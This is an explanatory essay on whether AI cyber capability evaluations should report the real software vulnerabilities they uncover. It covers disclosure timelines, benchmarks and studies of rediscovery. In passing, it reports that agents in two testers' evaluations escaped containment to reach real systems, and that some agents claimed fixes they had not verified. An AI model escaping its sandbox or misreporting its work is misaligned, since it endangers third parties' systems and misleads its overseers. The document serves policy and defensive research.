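# Reporting and Patching Real Vulnerabilities Found in AI Capability Evaluations

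## What evaluations, vulnerabilities and patches are, and the case for linking them

AI developers and governments run capability evaluations to learn how well AI models can attack computer systems. These tests measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone would let it do so in ordinary use. Irregular, which runs such tests for large AI developers, built its evaluation system to study how models behave in adversarial settings. When the company extended its tests to code closer to what businesses run, the system began to find real flaws in other people's software. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, these included three previously unknown flaws that now have fixes, and finding them "wasn't the original goal".

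An evaluator in that position knows of a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and that a criminal would like to know about. Should evaluators routinely report such flaws? And would doing so make it normal to run AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, on other people's live systems? Meanwhile, *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

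### From a bug to an installed fix

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), a handbook from a centre that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, traces vulnerabilities to design decisions and careless configuration as well as programming errors. A program can therefore be vulnerable without containing a bug in the strict sense.

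An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. It need not do damage; researchers often write one just to prove that a flaw is real. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if no patch exists yet, or if the people who could write one don't know about the flaw. The term covers two different situations, and Householder and colleagues mostly avoid it, but nearly everyone else in the field uses it.

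A CVE number is a public label for one vulnerability, which lets different people be sure they are discussing the same one. For example, CVE-2026-124251 denotes a critical flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. A journalist found the flaw and described it in Otto (2026), *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, organisations called numbering authorities assign the labels, each for a defined range of products. The CVE catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. It therefore omits many vulnerabilities in websites and cloud services, because their operators can often repair a fault immediately, and Householder and colleagues note that such repairs frequently lead to no public disclosure.

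An invented example shows how evaluations, vulnerabilities and patches are connected. Suppose a few hundred small libraries run the same open-source loan program on their own servers, and one volunteer maintains it. The right-hand column of the table uses a 2015 framework's names for the dates in a vulnerability's life, as listed in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026).

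| Date | What happens | Name of the date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | A contributor adds a search page and forgets a permission check, so any visitor can read borrowers' records | Introduced |
| 4 May 2026 | A model under evaluation flags the missing check | Discovered |
| 8 May | The evaluator's staff, having confirmed the flaw on their own copy, write privately to the maintainer | Vendor informed |
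| 15 May | The maintainer replies and agrees that the flaw is real | Vendor acknowledged |
| 12 June | The maintainer releases a corrected version | Vendor solution |
| 12 June | The maintainer publishes a notice with a CVE number | Disclosure |
| 16 June | A stranger posts a working exploit | Exploit published |
| 14 June to 30 July, and later | One library after another installs the update | Solution implemented |

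On 4 May the evaluator has only a finding, which is a suspected vulnerability that no person has confirmed. Triage means checking whether a finding is real, new and serious, and deciding what to do about it. The evaluator does some triage before writing to the maintainer, who does it again after receiving the report. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer privately first and the public later, so that a patch is ready by the time attackers can read about the flaw.

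The maintainer answered 7 days after the first letter was sent and released the patch 35 days after it was sent. A library that updated on 14 June ran the vulnerable version for 2 days after the patch came out. One that waited until 30 July ran it for 48 days, and a working exploit was on the internet for 44 of them. The patch protected a library only after someone installed it there. If the loan program had been a cloud service, one company would have updated it for every library at once.

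Real cases rarely have such a complete set of dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a dated patch for 15.7% of them, but they couldn't find the date someone told the vendor for any of them. Anyone measuring how quickly reports lead to fixes therefore has to work from partial records.

### How evaluators test a model's hacking ability

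The simplest cyber evaluations are sets of questions on subjects such as network protocols, cryptography and malware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes these from practical tests, in which the model must attack a target. Either kind can form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

The most common practical test is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The format is convenient because grading takes no judgement. Its limits led the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to build something larger. Ghanem (2025) named three of these limits in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*: the tasks lack realism, are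 not very complex, and poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders do.

Larger evaluations use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. One of the AI Security Institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026. The institute added that its ranges are easier than many real networks because no defender fights back and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

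By May 2026, the institute's researchers thought the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of its evaluation framework, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute had already announced harder ranges with active defences, and said it would also track how AI-enabled searches for vulnerabilities perform on real-world systems. If other evaluators also start testing on real code, which can contain flaws that the test's designers never planted, more of them will encounter such flaws, as Irregular did.

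Evaluators often run these tests with the model's safeguards switched off. A model sold to the public refuses many requests for help with an attack, and separate filters, called classifiers, block others, so a poor score might mean either that the model is weak or that it declined to try. OpenAI (2026), in a post on outside testing of its models, gives this as the reason for lowering safeguards. Testers want to measure underlying capability, and the set-up does not represent ordinary use. Evaluators may therefore find flaws that members of the public could not easily find with the same model, which affects how soon anyone else would find them. The test environment must also contain an agent that lacks its usual restraints. This containment sometimes failed in 2026, when agents in two testers' evaluations reached real systems outside the test.

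### What the agent is pointed at

Whether a test can harm a third party depends mostly on its target. A purpose-built exercise, such as most capture-the-flag tasks, is a system made for the test with deliberate weaknesses. When a model solves one, the evaluator learns about the model but not about software in real use.

A local copy is real code that testers run on their own machines. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses local copies for much of its benchmark. For this part, 15 real web applications were installed in isolated environments, and models were scored on 110 vulnerabilities in them. The models also reported valid flaws outside that list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a publicly available program. Local copies are so useful for defence because testers can find a flaw shared by every installation of the same version without involving anyone else's machine.

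A live target is a running system that belongs to someone other than the tester, such as a company's website or a hospital's booking service. Only tests on live targets touch other people's systems. A clumsy probe can interrupt a service or expose personal records, and testing without the owner's permission may well be a crime.

In practice, exercises and local copies are hard to separate. A range's network is invented, but the programs on its machines are often real, and a model can find new flaws in those too. Live targets are much easier to distinguish, because the distinction depends on who owns the machine. Evaluators can find and report flaws without testing live targets if they can download and run the software. Much software can't be downloaded, however. A cloud service exists only on its operator's computers, so an evaluator looking for flaws there would need either the operator's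 cooperation or a live target. The worry about normalising tests on live targets comes from these cases.

### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

People who say evaluations should help get software patched may mean any of three arrangements, which differ greatly in the money and effort they require.

The most modest way to link evaluations to patching is incidental reporting. Evaluators still design tests only to measure models, but if they find a real flaw, they tell the maintainer, as Irregular did. This takes little more than a contact address and some staff time, and it is hard to see a good argument for doing less, at least while the number of flaws stays small.

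Funded reporting goes further by covering everything the models flag. The evaluator, or whoever pays for the evaluation, employs people to confirm which flaws are real, report them and follow each case until a fix is out. A model can flag many suspected flaws, so an evaluator with no triage staff has to either ignore most of them or send them all to volunteers. Large-scale funding for securing software does exist. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. However, that spending does not oblige anyone to follow up on flaws that a routine evaluation happens to find.

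The most ambitious arrangement is targeted search, in which evaluators choose software to test because its flaws would be worth fixing. AI developers already run such searches outside their evaluations. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes several months of work with an unreleased model on widely used browsers and operating systems. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. One run confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and generated a patch for each, for $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,270 per vulnerability. That figure excludes the time the kernel's maintainers still have to spend reviewing the patches.

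Targeted search also makes a model's performance harder to measure. An evaluator who plants ten flaws can report that a model found seven, but nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so the evaluator can't calculate what share the model found. The program also changes whenever somebody fixes a flaw. Evaluation and disclosure also conflict over secrecy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says evaluations should be repeatable and ideally open to inspection, whereas coordinated disclosure requires the finder to keep a vulnerability secret until a patch is ready. Delaying publication would ease this conflict in many cases, but it would also delay evidence about the model that regulators and other developers may want quickly.

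### The case for routine reporting, in five premises

The argument for making any of this routine rests on five claims.

1. Evaluations find real vulnerabilities that nobody knew about. Irregular's experience and that of Liu and colleagues show that it happens. How often it happens, and how many false alarms come with each real flaw, is less clear.
2. Others would soon find the same vulnerabilities. If nobody else ever would, silence would be safe. Householder and colleagues warn that what one person can find another can too, and that the other may tell no one. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, needed six hours and two free AI models to find the WordPress flaw, in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites use. That shows how cheap searching has become. It does not show that two searchers will come upon the same flaw.
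3. Reports lead to fixes. Somebody has to read the report, believe it, and have the time and skill to act on it.
4. Fixes reach users before attackers do. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.
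5. Making this routine costs less than it saves. The bill includes the evaluator's staff, the maintainer's evenings and the work of installing updates. Hendrix and Faler mention 1,000 contractors whom Bank of America brought in to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and a week of outages in November 2026, at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator among others, which press reports linked to hurried patching. A looser attitude to live targets would belong on the bill too, if routine reporting encouraged one.

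Incidental reporting can survive some weakness in these claims, because it costs so little. Targeted search needs all five to hold fairly well.

Whether reporting a flaw reduces users' exposure depends on both the chance of rediscovery and the speed of updates. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw unaided, and *u* the share of users who install the patch before attackers can exploit what it reveals. If the evaluator stays silent, the expected share of users open to attack is *d*, since no one has a patch. If the evaluator reports the flaw and the maintainer publishes a fix, the share is 1 − *u*, assuming pessimistically that attackers exploit every flaw a fix reveals. Reporting then reduces exposure only when *d* + *u* is greater than 1. If 80% of users update in time, reporting helps when the chance of rediscovery is 30% and does harm when it is 10%. Real attackers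 ignore many published flaws, so the true threshold is lower. But cheap AI search raises *d*, which strengthens the case for reporting, and lowers *u* by giving users less time to install the patch, which weakens it.

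## How capability evaluations find unknown vulnerabilities

Evaluations have found unknown vulnerabilities in several ways. Sometimes a model working on an old flaw finds a different one by accident. In other cases, evaluators ask a model to look for any flaws in current code. Occasionally, the flaw is in the test equipment. Published results also give a rough idea of how many flaws evaluations find and how much sorting people must do to identify the ones worth reporting.

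### Accidental finds in a test on old flaws

The best public numbers come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its 1,507 tasks are based on flaws that the maintainers of 188 open-source projects had already fixed. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016 by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. Many failures would otherwise pass unnoticed, so OSS-Fuzz adds checks called sanitizers to each program. These halt the program with an error report when it misuses memory, for example by reading past the end of a block of data.

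In CyberGym's main task, a model gets a program's code from before a flaw was fixed and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input file that triggers it. A script then runs the file on the versions from just before and just after the fix. The model passes if the file crashes the earlier version but not the later one.

A file that crashes the fixed version fails the test, but it is also a clue. Either the fix was incomplete or the model has hit some other flaw. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such crashes across 60 projects. When they tried the files on the newest version of each program, 35 still caused a crash. They traced the causes by hand, removed duplicates and ended up with 9 zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. They also identified 18 old patches that had not fully fixed the flaw they were meant to fix. (The paper's introduction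 still gives older counts of 10 zero-days and 17 patches.)

The researchers spent more than $40,000 on model access, which they would have needed anyway to get their scores. Finding the 9 zero-days took only the extra work of sorting crashes. This makes reporting vulnerabilities found this way attractive, although 9 is a small yield from many thousands of runs.

Those runs used models from 2025, and stronger models seem more likely to find new flaws by accident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model, Astra, found and used two zero-days in addition to the flaws it was assigned. OpenAI was reporting both to the maintainers in September 2026. Liu and colleagues found the zero-day in ComfyUI by a similar accident.

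### Searching current code

Wang and colleagues also ran a search with no target. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects and asked for any input that would cause a crash. The table compares the results with the accidental finds.

| Part of the study | Crashes to examine | Confirmed zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental finds that still crashed the newest version | 35 | 9 |
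| Open search with GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| Open search with GPT-5 | 56 | 22 |

The two models found 4 of the same flaws, so the open search produced 25 different zero-days and the whole study produced 34. People had to examine 107 crashes to find those 34, or about three per flaw. This load was light because every finding came with a file that demonstrably crashed the program. Sorting can take far more work without such a check. Irregular reports that in May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan found a flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50.

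Wang and colleagues reported all 34 zero-days. At the time of writing, maintainers had patched 10, and 4 had CVE numbers.

Irregular's own three vulnerabilities came from a wider range of mistakes. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The QuickJS flaw was a memory error of the kind that sanitizers catch. One Soft Serve flaw involved unsafe control characters in text, and the other let an attacker make the server send network requests. An evaluator who looked only for memory errors would have missed both Soft Serve flaws. Irregular doesn't report how many programs it tested or how many false alarms it had to discard, so its findings are of little use for estimating discovery or false-alarm rates.

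A single exercise can also turn up both planted and real flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted flaws so that they could rank the teams. According to Irregular, the finalists detected 86% of these in the last round, up from 37% a year earlier. The competitors also found real flaws, not counted in these percentages, that outside maintainers could fix.

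More recently, evaluators have made searching for unknown flaws part of the test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of current phones, databases and other products, which the company sets up in its own controlled environment. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and no hint about how to reach it. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but in many the model can succeed only by finding a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same 226. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

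These runs exposed zero-days in a widely used database, in up-to-date phones and in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular says it has reported, or is reporting, all of them. It withholds the technical details and does not publish a total. Readers can't infer the total from the number of solved challenges, because some challenges involve known flaws and one new flaw might be enough to solve several. Adding up the flaws found in successive evaluations would also count some twice, because GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

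Evaluators have a practical reason to move towards current software because models now solve most of the tests on old flaws. The best single model scored 17.9% on CyberGym's main task at its launch in June 2025. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst reports that Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. By August 2026, TrendAI, another security company, had reported a score for its own system about 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%. TrendAI's system produced 30% of its proofs without calling a language model, so its score partly measures the tools around the model. Scores are also close together on CyberBench, a separate test of finding and patching bugs. Vals AI (2026) listed a top score of 80.36% on 5 November, at $3.66 per test, while a model costing five cents per test reached 75.36%.

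When evaluators replace these tests with current products, finding unknown flaws is no longer a rare accident. Before the test begins, evaluators should have someone ready to confirm and report any flaws.

### A test that also asks for patches

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the Berkeley design to cover repair. The benchmark contains 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 projects. The model gets the old code without a description of the vulnerability, and must find a flaw, produce an input that proves it, and write a patch. Scripts check that the input crashes the program, that the patch stops the crash, and that the project's own tests still pass. A final check runs the patched program on an input that triggers the flaw the designers had in mind.

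With a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 passed everything up to the final check on 65.9% of tasks but passed the final check on only 22.2%. In about 400 of the 920 tasks, it fixed a crash other than the one the designers intended. Shi and colleagues count these as successes, which seems fair because old code often contains several flaws. Some of the 400 crashes may come from the same mistake as the intended one, and maintainers may have fixed many of the others years ago. But some flaws could still be present today, and Shi and colleagues don't report checking for them. Running the inputs against current versions of the software, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs, would be an easy way to find out.

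Models were much better at fixing flaws than at finding them. On the first 615 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a working patch 82.3% of the time when it had the crash report and the triggering input, but only 19.2% of the time when it also had to find the flaw. A small share of the patches that passed blocked the crash where it occurred but left the underlying mistake in place, so Shi and colleagues recommend that people review the patches before using them. They also caught agents claiming fixes they had not checked, which is a good reason not to forward a model's own account of its findings to a maintainer.

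### Flaws in the test equipment

An evaluation depends on a lot of software besides the target, and an agent with hacking skills may find flaws in that software too. This happened at OpenAI, where an agent found a zero-day in a package proxy, a program that supplies test machines with software from outside. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor.

A mistake in a scoring script that the evaluator wrote concerns nobody else. It can still ruin the results, which is why Shi and colleagues blocked agents from editing the test files. A flaw in a bought or downloaded component also affects the other organisations that run it, so the vendor needs to know about it even though the finding has no place in the benchmark's score. An evaluator who reviews only the answers that models submit could easily miss such a flaw, since the evidence would be in the record of the agent's actions.

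### Why an evaluation is a poor bug hunt

A bug hunt, such as Anthropic's mass search of open-source code, is a search for flaws worth fixing. A capability evaluation may use the same model on the same program and still find fewer such flaws, because its designers want to measure what the model can do.

Capability evaluations use software that makes scoring easy. CyberGym covers memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, mostly in C and C++ programs. It would not include a missing permission check that let a loan program show borrowers' records to strangers, because the program would keep running without a crash. A bug hunter would do better to choose software by how many people depend on it and how badly a flaw could hurt them.

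Evaluations also stop early. CyberGym's instructions tell the agent to stop at the first crash, and the standard set-up cuts it off after 100 steps, but a vulnerability hunter who finds one piece of carelessly written code has good reason to keep looking nearby. Shi and colleagues suggest that agents would do better on their final check if developers told them to find and patch as many flaws as possible, which would make the test more like a vulnerability hunt.

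CyberGym gives a model the same credit for a harmless crash as for a flaw that would let an attacker take over a server. Companies that pay for vulnerability reports distinguish sharply between the two. The 40 real bug bounties in *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark that assigns dollar values to its tasks, ranged from $10 to $30,485.

Irregular points out that vulnerability hunts can show that a model finds real flaws, but can't fairly compare two models. The results depend on which system the searcher chose, when, with what tools and with how much luck. FrontierCyber is meant to make comparison fairer while still testing for real flaws. Every model starts from the same position with the same goal of causing a real security failure, and gets full credit only for a flaw that leads to one. However, Irregular chooses challenges to span a range of difficulty rather than to protect the most users.

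### When a crash counts as a vulnerability

A sanitizer detects misuse of memory, but a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can make use of it.

A model may crash an image library by calling it in a way that no real program does. Such a crash is a bug but not yet a vulnerability, because no attacker can reach the faulty code. According to Irregular, this commonly happens because the code doesn't run in the configuration people use, or because data from an attacker never gets to it. The bug may become a vulnerability if someone later writes a program that calls the library that way. The evaluator should still report it, but as an ordinary bug, and should say that there is no known way for an attacker to reach it.

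Many of CyberGym's 34 zero-days are near this border. Thirteen occur when a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and 11 when it runs out of a type of working memory, often because its input is too deeply nested. Flaws like these usually just crash the program, which is a serious problem for a server that thousands of people rely on but a minor one for a photo viewer that its owner can reopen. The other 10 are memory errors of kinds that can be more dangerous. The count of 34 is therefore accurate but a poor guide to how much harm the reports prevented.

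Proving that an attacker could use a flaw takes more skill than finding it. SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's own test based on OSS-Fuzz, Claude Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the rate of the company's most capable model but was much worse at turning them into exploits. An evaluator using a model like that will collect many findings of unknown severity. Even a working exploit may not show how serious a flaw is. GPT-6 Astra's attack on the browser engine succeeded with the browser's content sandbox, a barrier around web pages, switched off. Against an ordinary browser, the attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. The engine flaw is still a vulnerability, because attackers do combine flaws, but a report should mention that the sandbox was off.

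An incomplete old fix is harder to classify. The maintainers of GDAL, a library for map data, fixed one flaw in three separate changes. The agents in CyberGym worked from the first change alone and showed that it had left the flaw open, but the later changes had already closed it. Only one of the 18 incomplete patches left the newest version of a program vulnerable. That one qualifies as a zero-day because no complete fix existed, although the maintainers had known about the original flaw and presumably believed they had fixed it. It may be more urgent than an ordinary zero-day because attackers can use the published patch to find it.

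### Measuring a model and repairing the software

The best test of whether a model can discover flaws uses a flaw the model has never seen. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, the fix and descriptions of it can enter the training data of later models, which may then solve the task from memory. Keeping the flaw secret helps keep it out of training data, but leaves everyone who runs the software exposed.

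Researchers have tested whether models do better on flaws they may remember from training, but have found no clear effect. Wang and colleagues compared scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the earlier flaws and 12.5% on the later ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it solved only 8 of the 142 later tasks, too few to rule out chance. Shi and colleagues also found mixed results. Opus 4.5 hardly changed, while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that could also be due to chance. Samples this small could easily hide a moderate effect. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, OpenAI built its set of 20 newer V8 flaws because the model might have seen the original ones during training.

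A public fix can spoil a test for unknown vulnerabilities long before any model trains on it. In one FrontierCyber challenge, maintainers added a fix to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the run began, but the installed version did not yet have it. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the change and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that contained the fix. The challenge was meant to test the discovery of an unknown flaw, but it measured how fast a model could exploit one that had just become public.

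Many benchmark designers use only flaws that maintainers have already repaired. Wang and colleagues included a flaw only if its patch was at least three months old, and Shi and colleagues also used only flaws with published fixes. This protects users but leaves some doubt about whether a model found a flaw or remembered it from training. Wang and colleagues withhold the files that trigger the new flaws their agents found until a patch is available or 90 days have passed.

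Irregular accepts that its tasks will become outdated. It records the software versions, goals and scoring rules in a dated snapshot, and compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. It would not compare a June run with a September run, even on identical software, because some of the flaws might have become public over the summer. ZeroPath, a security company, keeps some tasks in its CatastropheBench hidden and restricts access to any exploits. It contacts the affected vendor first, and says the public result can wait until the vendor has had a chance to fix the flaw.

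None of these designers needs to leave a flaw unrepaired, and it is hard to see why any evaluator would. Scores from before the fix remain valid for the models tested, and the unpatched version is still useful for testing whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evaluator can no longer give next year's model the same discovery task, and replacing that task costs money. But strong models keep finding new flaws in current software, so replacements should be easy to find.

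Evaluators can report a flaw before they finish comparing models, because a private report to the maintainer puts nothing on the internet for a model to learn from. They can send the report as soon as someone has confirmed the flaw, then keep testing other models on a saved copy of the software while the maintainer prepares the fix. Clean testing is possible until the fix becomes public, which the 55-minute case suggests can be days before users receive it.

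## How likely others are to find the same vulnerability

An evaluator who keeps quiet about a flaw is relying on nobody else finding it. Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already knows about. Researchers argued about how often this happens for years before AI models could search code, and much of the argument was about how many flaws a program contains.

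### Rescorla's doubt

Finding flaws takes a lot of skilled work, and it isn't obvious that the work makes anyone safer. The classic statement of this doubt comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2005. Let *A* be the harm attackers do once a flaw is public, and *B* the extra harm they do while only they know about it. Publishing a fix costs *A* for certain, because many users update late. Silence costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw, and *A* + *B* if an attacker does. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

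*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *A*

*p* has to exceed 80% if secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, but only 20% if they do four times as much. The condition *d* + *u* > 1 is the same inequality, with harm measured as the share of users open to attack.

Rescorla estimated *p* indirectly, by asking whether searchers were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, reports about any one version of a program should have become rarer as it aged. A steady rate of reports would mean the supply was so large that two people would hardly ever find the same flaw. Rescorla used data from a US government index of vulnerabilities. Reports about Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no reliable decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

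Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a decline, although the method exaggerated it. The fitted curve implies that searchers would find half the remaining flaws in about 2.8 years. (The paper's text gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) Even on that estimate, Rescorla saw no net benefit in publishing, because people prefer harm later to harm now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, discovery by an attacker has to be at least 12% worse than discovery by a defender for publishing to bring a net benefit. If the discount rate is 12% a year, it has to be at least 52% worse. Rescorla thought even the lower figure unlikely, because secret attacks tend to come to light and, since patching is slow, much of the harm follows publication anyway.

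The argument is weakest where it infers an unlimited supply of flaws from a steady flow of reports. Reports could have stayed steady because more people were searching as the easy flaws ran out, and Rescorla acknowledged having no separate measure of effort. The calculation also assumes that searchers find flaws in random order. Rescorla pointed out that a fixed order would favour publishing, because the next searcher would soon reach the same flaw.

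### Evidence that the supply can run down

Critics immediately challenged the assumption that vulnerabilities are found in random order. On a cryptography mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experience showed a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and the bugs others find. Rescorla (2004) replied that rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough. In a later message, which Simon (2004) quotes, Rescorla asked why obvious errors survive for years in popular code if two auditors would find the same ones. Perhaps hardly anyone had audited that code. If so, rediscovery rates were low at the time because few people were searching, and they are a poor guide to a period when anyone can have a model search any program.

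Andy Ozment looked for rediscovery directly in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% of vulnerabilities had more than one credited finder, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). Under Rescorla's inequality, that rate justifies publishing only if secret attacks do more than eleven times as much harm as public ones.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, then tested whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs down. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, through 7.5 years and fifteen versions. They separated old code from new to track the flaws present at the start, which accounted for 62% of all reported vulnerabilities. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these flaws became less frequent over time. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s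 Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure.

These results show that repair can make some programs safer, which Rescorla's data could neither confirm nor rule out. They don't show that it makes software in general safer. Reports may also fall because searchers lose interest, while Rescorla's steady rate could have hidden a decline in the number of vulnerabilities left if searchers were working harder.

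### Sparse and dense flaws

Flaws are sparse when a program contains few of them and dense when it contains far more than searchers are likely to find. If two people each find five flaws at random in a program that has 10, they will have 2.5 in common on average, and each fix removes a tenth of the flaws an attacker could use. If the program has 10,000 flaws, only about one in 400 such pairs of searches will produce a match. Each fix then removes one ten-thousandth of the flaws, which makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one.

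Experts have disagreed about how plentiful vulnerabilities are. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) contrasts Bruce Schneier's view that they are plentiful with Dan Geer's view that they are scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. Counting reported vulnerabilities can't settle the matter, because the count leaves out flaws that nobody has found. In OpenBSD, for example, Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of new or altered code, or about one per 30,000 lines, but the total including undiscovered flaws is unknown.

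Rescorla conceded that some flaws are obvious enough for people to keep finding them, while nearly all of the many others remain undiscovered. Most real programs probably contain both kinds. Fixing an obvious flaw is worth much more, because others would soon have used it. As models improve, more of the other flaws become obvious.

The density of vulnerabilities also affects how much reporting is worth doing. OpenAI's 948 confirmed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel suggest that even heavily examined code can contain many. If an evaluation happened to find three of them, fixing those three would leave an attacker many others to use. Fixing all 948 might noticeably reduce what a similar search could find later. High density therefore weakens the case for incidental reporting more than the case for a large targeted search.

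### Two measurements from 2017

The two main studies of rediscovery appeared within months of each other and reported very different rates. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, covering 2002 to 2016. They divided the period into one-year windows and calculated the share of the group's secret vulnerabilities that outsiders had publicly disclosed by the end of each window. The median share was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40%.

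Herr and colleagues used records of flaws reported to software makers, mainly flaws of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
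| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

The gap is widest over short periods. After three months, others had also reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. Both rates are at least ten times RAND's 90-day figure.

Much of the difference comes from whose discoveries each study compared. RAND measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that one skilled group had kept for use in attacks. Such a group has reason to prefer flaws that are hard to find, and may use different methods to look for them. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two reporters found the same vulnerability, even if one of them was Google's own automated testing system. They studied products whose makers pay for reports, which attracts many searchers.

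RAND's headline figure, a median of 5.76% a year, looks low beside its other results. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider discloses the underlying flaw. At a constant rate, that is about 13.5% a year, more than double the headline figure. The lifetime estimate comes from a narrower set of 127 exploits, and a median understates the average when disclosures come in clumps. With 30-day windows, the median was zero. Using 13.5% as RAND's yearly rate brings the two studies much closer together, though the gap over the first few months remains.

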